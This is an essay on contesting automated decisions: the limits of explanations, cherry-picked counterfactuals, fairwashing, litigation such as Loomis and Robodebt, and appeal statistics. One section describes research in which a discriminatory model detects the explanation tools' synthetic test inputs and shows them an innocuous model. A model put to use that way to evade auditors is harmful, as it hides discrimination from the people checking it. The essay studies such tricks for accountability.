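An explanation that looks absurd may still not justify reversing a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, imagine a loan applicant who learns from LIME, an explanation method, that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. She might reasonably conclude that the model is faulty. They prove that even if her intuition is correct, its conflict with the explanation shows only that the model is inaccurate for some set of data close to hers. The model may still be right about her. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so a bank could accept her point and still refuse the loan.

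*The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of what explanations the GDPR requires, concludes that people need to know how a model works and why it reached a particular decision before they can contest it. If Freiesleben and colleagues are right, even someone who knows both may lack good grounds for a reversal. They propose stronger grounds:

1. The data about the person was wrong, and the correct data would have changed the result.
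2. The model ignored evidence that should have overruled it. A student whom software accuses of cheating might have dated drafts of her essay.
3. Equally good models disagree about the person.

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as its random starting numbers. Suppose a bank could train 100 models that differ only in such choices and perform about equally well overall. For one applicant, 70 of them would refuse credit and 30 would approve it. If her data justifies a refusal, 30 models are wrong about her, and if it justifies approval, 70 are. The bank uses one of the 100, picked in effect at random, so the chance that it is wrong about her is at least 30%. She could never discover this from an explanation of the one model the bank uses. The bank would have to train the others and tell her their results.

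### Who chooses the explanation?

A bank usually chooses which true explanation an applicant gets. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender, Bob, who tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds. Bob has not told her that she would also have got the loan the first time if she had been a man. He had said he preferred explanations that change as few factors as possible, and by that standard he should have given her the gender explanation.

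Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one by the standard the provider really uses. They tested how easily an auditor could catch this, using a standard dataset about American adults. Their imaginary provider avoided every counterfactual that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status, but claimed to choose those with the fewest changes. An auditor with the provider's full code would have found nothing wrong in the first ten cases. In the first 100, eight explanations changed more factors than necessary.

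Auditors with less access have a harder task, because common methods for finding counterfactuals rely on random search and give different results each time. Hinns and colleagues compared runs that could change any factor with runs that avoided the sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the runs that avoided sensitive factors produced explanations with fewer changes on average, which is usually considered better. An auditor who doesn't know the random settings can't easily tell deliberate selection from luck. Customers who pool their letters but have no access to the method have almost no chance of telling the difference. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend constraining the procedure instead of trying to detect manipulation afterwards. For example, a regulator could make a bank commit to a method and its random settings before seeing any results.

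An accurate counterfactual that doesn't mention race is not evidence that race was irrelevant. When Wachter and colleagues asked what would give each law student an average predicted grade, the answers for Black students included being white. The answers for white students mentioned only exam scores, although they came from the same model. Ruling out discrimination would mean checking each sensitive characteristic and every combination of them. Huang and Grote note that a model might reject a woman who would also have been rejected as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but accepted as a white man. Five characteristics with two possible values each give 31 combinations to check. Huang and Grote would let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with a caseworker to help them choose.

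### Explanations that hide discrimination

Bob's explanation was true but selective. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest company could also build a model that misleads the explanation tools.

The researchers exploited the invented cases that LIME and SHAP use. Because the tools alter details more or less at random, many of these cases look unlike any real person, and a second program can learn to recognise them. The researchers used such a program to send cases that looked real to a discriminatory model and cases that looked invented to an innocuous one. Real people therefore got discriminatory decisions, while the explanation tools mostly tested the innocuous model.

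Slack and colleagues tried this on data about criminal defendants, crime rates in American communities, and German borrowers. The discriminatory models used only race for the first two and only gender for the borrowers. With the simplest version of the disguise, LIME ranked an irrelevant factor first in every case for the defendants and communities, and in 91% of cases for the borrowers. The same disguise was less effective against SHAP overall. It removed race or gender from first place in 100% of the communities' cases, 84% of the defendants' and 85% of the borrowers'. A more elaborate disguise removed race from first place in SHAP's explanations less often, in 67% of the defendants' cases and 71% of the communities'.

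The disguise had weaknesses. A model built to hide its discrimination from LIME did not hide it from SHAP. The versions built for SHAP gave a different result from the original discriminatory model in 9% to 25% of cases, so a company would have to accept some unintended decisions. An auditor who ignored the explanations and compared results would have caught the LIME version at once, because its decisions on real people depended entirely on race or gender. One group always got the favourable result and the other never did, so the impact ratio that New York requires for hiring software would have been zero. Wachter and colleagues had already argued that large-scale statistics are generally better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias.

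A company can also leave a discriminatory model unchanged and give a misleading description of it. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Their program searches for a short list of rules that closely imitates an unfair model but looks much fairer, which the company could then publish as its explanation. The imitation can be close because a few rules may reproduce most of the model's decisions while leaving out the most unfair ones.

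Later work has clarified when auditors can detect misleading explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers have proved fairwashing remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards and doesn't inspect the model. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It repeats the attack by Slack and colleagues and finds that a new scoring method always rated the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. But the scores are averages over many explanations, and an applicant who has been refused sees only the explanation for her own case.

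All these tests took place in laboratories, and they don't show that any lender has disguised its model. Deliberate deception takes skill and exposes a company to serious legal risk if an employee talks. Cherry-picking is the more likely problem in practice, since it needs no tampering and can happen by accident when a programmer excludes sensitive factors to give customers advice they can use. In either case, an explanation that lists race as a factor is a good reason to investigate, but one that doesn't list it gives little reassurance.

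### Do explanations help people find mistakes?

Many studies of explanations measure whether people feel fairly treated. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) describes an experiment in which 267 people read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank has refused her a loan. Some participants learned how much each factor had counted in the decision and what would have changed it, while others saw only which facts Kim had supplied. The descriptions also varied in whether an employee checked the software's low-confidence cases and whether Kim could appeal.

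Explanations made participants think the bank had informed Kim more fairly, and a right to appeal made them rate the procedure as fairer. It hardly mattered whether Kim could send new information or have a different person decide. The employee's checks made no detectable difference, and the data was about seven times more likely if the checks had no effect than if they had one. Even with an appeal, participants tended to rate Kim's say in the process and her influence on the outcome as low. They were judging how fair the process seemed, and nobody tested whether they could find a mistake in Kim's file.

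A larger experiment suggests that how much people like such rights is a poor guide to how well those rights correct errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems. The systems' features varied at random, as did the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

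| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The value people placed on an appeal differed by less than three points between the most and least accurate systems. If they wanted an appeal mainly to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more in a system that made more of them. They may like being heard for its own sake, or they may doubt that a review would help, since the descriptions didn't say how often reviews succeeded. Either way, an employer could probably make applicants happier by adding an explanation and an appeal that never corrected anything.

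*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) offers a questionnaire that comes closer to measuring whether an explanation reveals an error. It has separate questions about whether information helps people correct misunderstandings about their situation and whether it shows them a feasible action. Advice to stay at an address for another year should score well on feasible actions and badly on correcting misunderstandings. But the questionnaire still measures people's opinions, and someone who doesn't know that her file contains an error can't report that the explanation failed to reveal it.

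Some evidence on errors comes from people who use AI advice to make decisions about others. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people who used AI help to report illegal content online. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell most for "near-miss" errors and least for errors outside the scope of the question. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation of how biased it was. The explanations made their decisions fairer, but this doesn't show that they helped participants notice when the AI was wrong. The study was also small, and the researchers generated the explanations at random instead of taking them from a working model.

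These results don't transfer directly to a refused applicant. If her file wrongly lists a default, she knows at once that she never had one, while a loan officer may have no reason to doubt it. But an explanation helps her use that knowledge only if it mentions the relevant fact in a form she can recognise. Yurrita Semperena also interviewed people who had rented out their homes, and showed them a letter saying that an algorithm had flagged their property as an illegal holiday rental. The accompanying explanation listed weights such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous. Participants wanted to know what they had supposedly done, and one replied, "Don't give me these numbers." The street code would not have helped someone who hadn't rented out her home to prove that the flag was wrong.

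Counterfactuals use plainer language but may be harder to follow than their supporters expect. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who assessed loan applications generally understood the information on their screens less well when it included counterfactuals. This result may not apply to applicants, because a single sentence in a refusal letter is simpler than a screen full of data.

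### Would simpler models solve the problem?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use interpretable models, which people can read directly, instead of explaining complicated models after the fact. As Slack and colleagues summarise her criticism, such explanations may not match what the model computes. When the bank's rule is a short formula, anyone who has it can work out the score, and nobody needs LIME or SHAP to estimate which factors mattered.

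Simple models also make a provider's dishonest explanations easier to detect. Hinns and colleagues show that some sets of counterfactuals could not all come from a simple model. An auditor who knows that a bank uses a simple model can therefore sometimes prove that the bank's explanations are false or incomplete. This kind of check is realistic in consumer lending, where banks have long used simple scorecards. But they do so mostly by custom, and neither the GDPR nor the AI Act limits how complex a model may be.

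The formula 2I − 3D + 0.5Y is about as interpretable as a model can be, yet the bank could still tell the applicant only about her address. If the bank gave her the formula and the data it used, the formula is simple enough that she could calculate all three counterfactuals herself, and she would see a default that she doesn't recognise. She loses most of this advantage if the bank treats the formula as a trade secret.

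A simple model can also discriminate without mentioning race, for example through postcodes in a segregated city. Slack and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such correlations make bias hard to detect and prevent even in a completely transparent model. People's sense of which factors are fair isn't a dependable safeguard either. Wachter and colleagues describe a study in which models that mostly used factors people considered fair were less accurate and slightly more racist.

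Simplicity also doesn't remove the grounds for reversal that Freiesleben and colleagues identify. Two short formulas can fit a bank's past loans equally well and give different results for the same applicant, and neither can account for a fact that it has no variable for. If a stranger's default is wrongly attributed to her, she loses three points however clearly the bank sets out the sum. To get those points back, she has to show that the default isn't hers, and the proof is probably in the records of a lender she has never dealt with.

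## What does a challenge need besides an explanation?

The woman whose file contains a stranger's default still needs proof, a hearing, a standard for judging her case and a correction, even if she is told why she was refused. Matthew Stewart, an independent researcher, uses much the same list in *Beyond Explanation* to classify failed challenges.

### Five kinds of failure

1. No explanation. An employer rejects an application without giving a reason, so the applicant doesn't know what to dispute.
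2. No evidence. A lender writes "insufficient credit history", but the applicant can't check how it assessed her history or how it treated similar people.
3. No forum. A website removes a post and tells the author when it did so, but it has no appeals process.
4. No standards. A platform accepts appeals but has never published what counts as a wrong decision, so its reviewers can answer however they like.
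5. No remedy. A credit bureau admits that a record is wrong and leaves it as it is.

Stewart argues that most research and regulation deals with only the first kind. The kinds overlap, since a reason as vague as "failed to meet requirements" may satisfy the law but give the applicant no useful information. Their order can also vary. Stewart presents them as stages, with evidence before the forum, but people often get their evidence through the forum, because a court can order a company to hand over its records.

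### What happened in 168 cases

Stewart collected 168 disputes over automated decisions in 19 countries from 2012 to 2025. They concern jobs, housing, credit, healthcare, criminal justice, public benefits and online platforms. He counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Challengers had full access to evidence if they obtained the input data, the outputs, and either the software's logic or comparable cases. They had partial access if they had only the outputs or could infer a pattern from aggregate figures.

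| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the resolved cases, challengers with at least some access won 101 of 109 (93%), while those with none won 1 of 11 (9%). The one win without access was in California, where the state's unemployment agency had locked out large numbers of claimants. The agency gave way after public outcry and pressure from legislators, so nobody had to prove anything in court.

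The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Challengers with access won 92% to 94% of the time, whether the organisation had given them a detailed explanation, a partial one or none. Challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access lost, though there were only four such cases.

All six failures with full access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, an American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He may overstate its role, since the Supreme Court decided one of the six, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, under an anti-terrorism law. Either way, a claim that the law doesn't recognise will fail even with good evidence.

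### Why the gap doesn't prove that access wins cases

Stewart's data can't show that access to evidence causes success, and he doesn't claim that it does. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so many people without evidence never appear in the records. Judges may also order disclosure because a case is strong, and the case may then win for the same reason.

The way he found cases probably widened the gap. He drew some from regulators' published enforcement actions, taking consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000. Nearly all of these count as successes by his definition, and the agencies that brought them can usually demand a company's records. Challengers had access in all 34 resolved cases he lists under government agencies.

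His rule for borderline cases adds to the problem. He recorded partial access if challengers could state a specific, testable claim, such as that the software penalised applicants over 50, and no access if they claimed only that it was biased. Two people who had seen the same documents could therefore have ended up in different rows of the table, and the one with the vaguer claim was more likely to lose whatever access they had.

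Stewart also did all the coding himself. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he made the same judgement about access in 47 of them, which shows that he was consistent but not that anyone else would have agreed with him. He describes the challengers in three losing cases, against Redfin, LinkedIn and Macy's, as having access, but lists them in his appendix as having none. Going by the appendix, challengers without access won 1 case in 14.

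The open cases could matter more. If every open case without access succeeded and every open case with access failed, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it. That is very unlikely, but the final gap could be much smaller than the one in the table.

It is plausible that people without evidence rarely win in court, because courts ask for proof. We can't tell from the study how many of them would win if they had it, but Stewart's main argument doesn't depend on that number. He thinks it is unfair for a challenge to fail because the challenger couldn't get any evidence, rather than because the evidence is against it.

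### A right to test the decision

Stewart proposes a right to run the software again with altered inputs, which he calls counterfactual interrogation. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, it lets the affected person choose which change to examine. His example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, and the process would go roughly like this:

1. An employer's software gives Maria a score of 0.42, when she needed 0.60. The rejection notice tells her that she has 30 days to ask for a test.
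2. The employer gives her access to a test copy of the version that rejected her. If it hasn't kept that version, whoever hears her appeal presumes in her favour.
3. She submits her application again with one detail changed, and can do this up to 50 times. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. With her real graduation year but a man's name, it is 0.58.
4. Each time, she sees the new score, its margin of uncertainty and her rank among applicants. She sees nothing of the model's inner workings.
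5. A large enough difference gives her grounds for an appeal. It might take her past the pass mark, as the graduation year did, or move her more than 15 places in a ranking of 100.
6. The employer must justify the difference to an independent adjudicator. If it can't say why the graduation year should matter, she wins.

The woman with the merged credit file could use such a test to delete the default and see her score rise. This would show that the default had lowered her score, but she would still have to prove that it wasn't hers.

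Companies will object that applicants could learn to game the software. Stewart replies that 50 tests reveal very little about a model with dozens of inputs. He adds that American civil rights groups have sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords since 1968 without the gaming that critics predicted. His reply is weaker if hundreds of applicants pool their results, a risk he rates as medium to high. For fraud detection, he would let only licensed representatives or regulators run the tests.

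Companies could cheat too. Slack and colleagues built discriminatory models that behaved well whenever they detected a test, and a similar trick could defeat this right. Stewart suggests surprise audits and penalties, so applicants would still depend on a regulator to prevent cheating.

Some results will also be false alarms. Suppose an irrelevant change has a 2% chance of producing a large difference by chance. Someone who tries 50 such changes has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). A false alarm would only allow an appeal, not reverse a sound decision, but somebody would have to hear that appeal.

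The proposal handles trade secrets fairly well, since the company shares results but keeps the model. Stewart gives less attention to privacy. Maria's tests expose nobody else's data, but he also wants people to be able to compare their treatment with that of similar applicants, which might expose those applicants' data. The company would also keep records for three years, and a record of Maria testing different ages, names and disabilities would be sensitive.

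Stewart estimates that the testing equipment would add less than 10% to the cost of deploying the software. He assumes that few people would use it, because only about 4% of American credit consumers dispute their records each year. The estimate doesn't seem to include the cost of adjudicators. It also fits software that scores each person separately, unlike the software a Houston school district used, in which every teacher's score depended on all the others. The district told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying to run the whole analysis again.

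### Four disputes with public authorities

The Houston dispute is one of four in which a public authority used a formula to make a serious decision about people. The disputes differ in what those people knew and what they could do about the decision.

| Dispute | What people knew | What they couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Loomis: a prison sentence in Wisconsin | His risk scores and the answers behind them | See how the software weighed the answers |
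| Houston: teachers' jobs | Their scores, the general method and which students counted | Recalculate a score or have a mistake corrected promptly |
| K.W. v. Armstrong: care budgets in Idaho | The amounts that made up each budget | Tell why a budget had fallen, or have a hearing officer change it |
| Robodebt: benefit debts in Australia | How much the government demanded | Make one person's successful appeal count for everyone else |

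### A risk score in Wisconsin

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely offenders are to commit further crimes. Loomis scored as high risk on all of its three scales. The judge mentioned this when ruling out probation and imposed sentences totalling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

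As the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) explains, Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record that came with the scores, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12). He couldn't check how the software turned these answers into a score, because its maker, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. He argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information.

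The court disagreed because Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could dispute the answers or argue that other facts contradicted the scores. This only partly answers his complaint, because a defendant can confirm that he has 12 arrests without knowing whether the software gives them too much weight. The state couldn't reassure him either, since it had not yet tested the software's accuracy on people in Wisconsin.

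But seeing the weights would probably not have shortened his sentence. The sentencing judge said later that it would have been the same without the scores, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the sentence if the judge had never referred to the scores. Loomis also had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on an improper factor, such as Loomis's sex, and his evidence was mostly the judge's own account. Under a presumption like the one in Colorado's draft rules, the state would have had to show that the judge reached the decision independently.

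The court did restrict how judges use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also carry written warnings, including one that the weights are secret, but the ruling gave later defendants no way to learn the weights.

Evidence about a model may not help a challenger much if the judges can't follow it. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". Stewart attributes the phrase to the court and applies it to the software's opacity. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Abrahamson also thought the court was wrong to turn down a written submission from Northpointe.

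### Teachers' scores in Houston

The Houston teachers also faced a secret formula, but a federal judge let their case go ahead. Their union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine of them, according to Education Week (2017). The district had rated teachers with software from the company SAS, which compared their students' progress on tests with the state average. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

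In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information they received. Their expert also failed, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could. The district did not check the scores. Even a tiny error could change a teacher's rating, since a teacher with an index of −2.01 got a worse rating than one with −1.99.

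The judge relied on a 1982 ruling about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them tested again, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. The judge held that the teachers likewise had a right to test the accuracy of the evidence against them. That right is narrower than Stewart's proposal because it lets people repeat a calculation but not try different inputs.

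The district argued that the teachers' rights couldn't force SAS to reveal its trade secrets. The judge agreed but said that trade secrets didn't entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. If the district couldn't let teachers check the scores, the proper remedy was to overturn the policy of using the scores, without making SAS reveal its secrets.

The judge rejected the teachers' other claims. One was that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching, but the law allows governments to use "blunt tools". The right to check a score could therefore protect a teacher from a data-entry mistake, but not from a formula that measured teaching badly.

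The ruling didn't decide the remaining claim, and the two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on the scores, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, so the lawsuit's main effect may have been to keep the district from using such scores again.

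Nobody outside the company could check the formula in either case, but this counted against the challenger in Wisconsin and against the authority in Houston. The main reason is that the scores mattered more in Houston, where low scores were official grounds for losing a job and the judge didn't believe a hearing officer would feel free to ignore them. The Houston case isn't among Stewart's 168, and it complicates his pattern because the teachers succeeded by showing that they could not get the evidence. A borrower refused by a private bank couldn't easily do the same. The teachers' contracts gave them a constitutional interest in keeping their jobs, and she has no such claim against the bank.

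### Care budgets in Idaho

Idaho uses Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, to pay for the care of adults with developmental disabilities who live outside institutions. In 2011 the state's health department cut many of their budgets. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a decision by the US District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how the department calculated the budgets. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and software turned them into a dollar amount. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments.

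People received copies of these figures but could hardly tell from them why their budgets had fallen. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented them, reports in its summary *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the department called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets".

They sued in January 2012, and the court suspended the cuts while the case continued, restoring the earlier budgets and barring new reductions until the department could explain them properly. The Ninth Circuit upheld the suspension on appeal in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). By then, the suspension protected everyone in the programme, about 3,600 people. The Houston teachers had no such protection. The union identified 12 members whom the district had tried to dismiss over low scores, and all of them resigned, retired or moved to other posts without going through termination proceedings.

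The lawsuit also revealed how the department had built its formula. The department began with 3,512 people's records but could use only 733, because so many were wrong or incomplete. One listed a budget of $24 million. The department estimated that the formula gave up to 15% of people too little, but it had never checked how many. It had once let people ask for a human to reconsider the software's figure, and 62% of budgets went up after reconsideration, but it later abolished that step.

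The remaining appeals were an example of Stewart's fifth kind of failure. A hearing officer could confirm a decision or send it back to the official who made it, but could not change a budget. In March 2016 the court held that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* reports.

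In a settlement the court approved in January 2017, the department agreed to build a better system. It chose an assessment tool from an outside publisher. The publisher refused to let people see the scoring manual, even when they were appealing a cut. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2023) notes that the publisher was selling the same manual on its website. In April 2023 the publisher announced that it would not renew the contract. The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work, but as of November 2025 the state still had no fair new system, according to the ACLU of Idaho.

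The suspension helped people in Idaho more than anything they learned about the formula did. Delay usually hurts the person waiting for a decision, but here people kept their care while the state waited. The court couldn't make the department good at designing a new system, though, and the state has had to keep funding any budgets it was right to cut. Suspension also helps only people who already have something to lose. If a court suspended a bank's refusal, the applicant still wouldn't have a loan.

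### Robodebt

Under Robodebt, which ran on a large scale from 2016 to 2019, the Australian government demanded that people repay benefits they had supposedly not been entitled to. The software spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the next six. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden earnings while on benefits.

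Usually, someone who claims a debt has to prove it. Robodebt in effect reversed this burden by making people find old payslips to show that the average was wrong. If they couldn't, or didn't reply, the government could treat the average as correct.

Some people appealed to a tribunal and won. From 2017 it ruled in several cases that an average couldn't prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. These people had a forum, a standard and a remedy. But the government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question, and the government kept sending demands to everyone else.

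The scheme collapsed once the government had to defend the method itself in court. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, sued on behalf of Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a supposed debt. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had no lawful basis, and it stopped raising debts from averages alone. It later repaid more than A$700 million.

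In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, found that the Robodebt scheme had been neither fair nor lawful, and that officials had received legal advice against averaging before it began. *Beyond Explanation* lists Robodebt as a successful challenge with full access to evidence and cites the commission. But the commission gathered its evidence after the government had abandoned the scheme, so that access can't explain why the challengers won.

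### Who can keep a case going?

Amato had legal aid, the Houston teachers had a union with over 6,100 members, and the people in Idaho had the ACLU. In 2016 the Idaho court awarded their lawyers $400,234 for four years of work, noting that the department had fought them on every issue. The award was about 16 times the starting figure in the budget calculation above, so nobody could sensibly have paid that much to defend one budget. Legal help isn't always enough, since Loomis had a lawyer and an expert witness and still lost.

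Many people never get to court. Leslie (2024), in *AI and automation*, describes the experience of British lawyers and campaigners who deal with automated decisions. People often hesitate to sue an authority when they depend on it for benefits or immigration status. If they do threaten to sue, the authority often resolves their problem before the case begins, and a lawyer can hardly advise them to turn down money they need for the sake of strangers. The system then stays the same for everyone else.

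An organisation can choose a case with wider consequences and pursue it to the end. Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022) warns that few organisations have the money and expertise, and that courts may turn them away if they can't show that they have a right to sue or that particular people suffered harm. This is a serious obstacle when software does a little harm to many people. If an error costs 100,000 people £50 each, the total is £5 million, but none of them would hire a lawyer to recover £50.

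## How often do appeals and human review correct wrong decisions?

Few people take an automated decision to court. More often they ask the organisation to review it, which is cheaper and sometimes works. Companies and regulators publish the share of these appeals that succeed. That share leaves out everyone who never appealed, so even a high share doesn't show that the process corrects most mistakes.

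### What 200 appeals can show

Take an invented lender that refuses 10,000 applications, 2,000 of them wrongly. Suppose 10% of the people it wrongly refused appeal, and 80% of their appeals succeed:

2,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 160

The lender has corrected 160 of its 2,000 errors, or 8%. The other 1,840 people are still without a loan, including 40 who appealed and should have won. A perfect appeals panel would have corrected only 200 errors, because only 200 of the people wrongly refused a loan appealed. Doubling the number of those appeals would help more people than a perfect panel would, even if the current panel got no better.

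The 80% success rate also doesn't show that 20% of the lender's refusals are wrong. Suppose a second lender refuses 10,000 people, only 400 of them wrongly, and half of those 400 appeal. Like the first lender, it loses 160 of 200 appeals. Outsiders see the same figures for both lenders, although the first makes five times as many mistakes and the second corrects 40% of its own.

The success rate of appeals also depends on how many people with weak cases appeal. If 1,000 people whom the first lender had rightly refused also appealed and lost, its appeal success rate would drop from 80% to 13% (160 ÷ 1,200), but it would still correct the same 160 errors.

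In real data, a reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong, since the applicant may have added a missing document. An unsuccessful appeal doesn't prove the decision was right either.

### Denials by American health insurers

American health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning that they must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, examined these requests in the private plans that many older Americans choose in place of traditional Medicare. It found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those at least in part. By these figures, appeals changed 9.3% of all denials, or about 380,000, and left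 about 3.7 million unchanged.

Nobody knows how many of those 3.7 million unappealed denials were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, nearly three million of the requests should have been approved. The true number is probably lower, because doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) contains KFF's newest figures, which are for 2025. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. The 67% can't be compared with the previous year's higher figure, because it covers only the largest insurers and only non-urgent requests. Insurers only had to publish percentages, not the number of appeals they received, so these figures can't be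 used to calculate what share of all 2025 denials were corrected on appeal.

Appeals correct far fewer of the bills that marketplace insurers refuse to pay after treatment. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or 0.3%, and insurers upheld 165,863. KFF puts the share upheld at 66%, though its counts give 63%. By those counts, appeals reversed about 97,000 denials, or about one in 900.

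That figure makes the process look somewhat worse than it is. A hospital that misspelt a patient's name can send a corrected claim without appealing, and only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity. But in a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of people with marketplace plans knew they could take a dispute to an outside reviewer.

In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined 19 insurers' June 2024 decisions on admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials and won 95% of those appeals, so appeals reversed about 17% of all denials. The contractor naviHealth processed half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that were appealed. UnitedHealth,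 which owns naviHealth, reversed 99.7% of all its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that the same 19 insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals. An insurer's average across services can therefore hide a service where nearly all appealed denials are reversed.

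None of these figures separates denials by software from denials by staff. Insurers do use AI to review requests, and KFF thinks this partly explains why they typically answer within about a day, but staff can also decide quickly. In a 2023 lawsuit, patients' families alleged, based on successful appeals, that a naviHealth program called nH Predict had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denied that the program made coverage decisions. Either way, successful appeals don't establish the program's error rate, because the people who appealed may have had much stronger cases than those who didn't.

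### Complaints about social media

Social media companies make many more decisions than insurers do, and at TikTok, software makes most of them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. Users can then complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body.

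*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed 630 million moderation decisions that eight large platforms reported to an EU database for the second half of 2025. TikTok classified 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Social Media Today reports that TikTok made roughly 104 million removals in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by software without human review.

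Outsiders know much less about the other platforms. Facebook and Instagram classified none of their decisions in the database as fully automated, although their own reports describe extensive automated moderation. X classified nearly all its decisions as involving no automation but reported making them on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Users of these platforms often can't find out whether they are challenging a decision made by a person or by a program.

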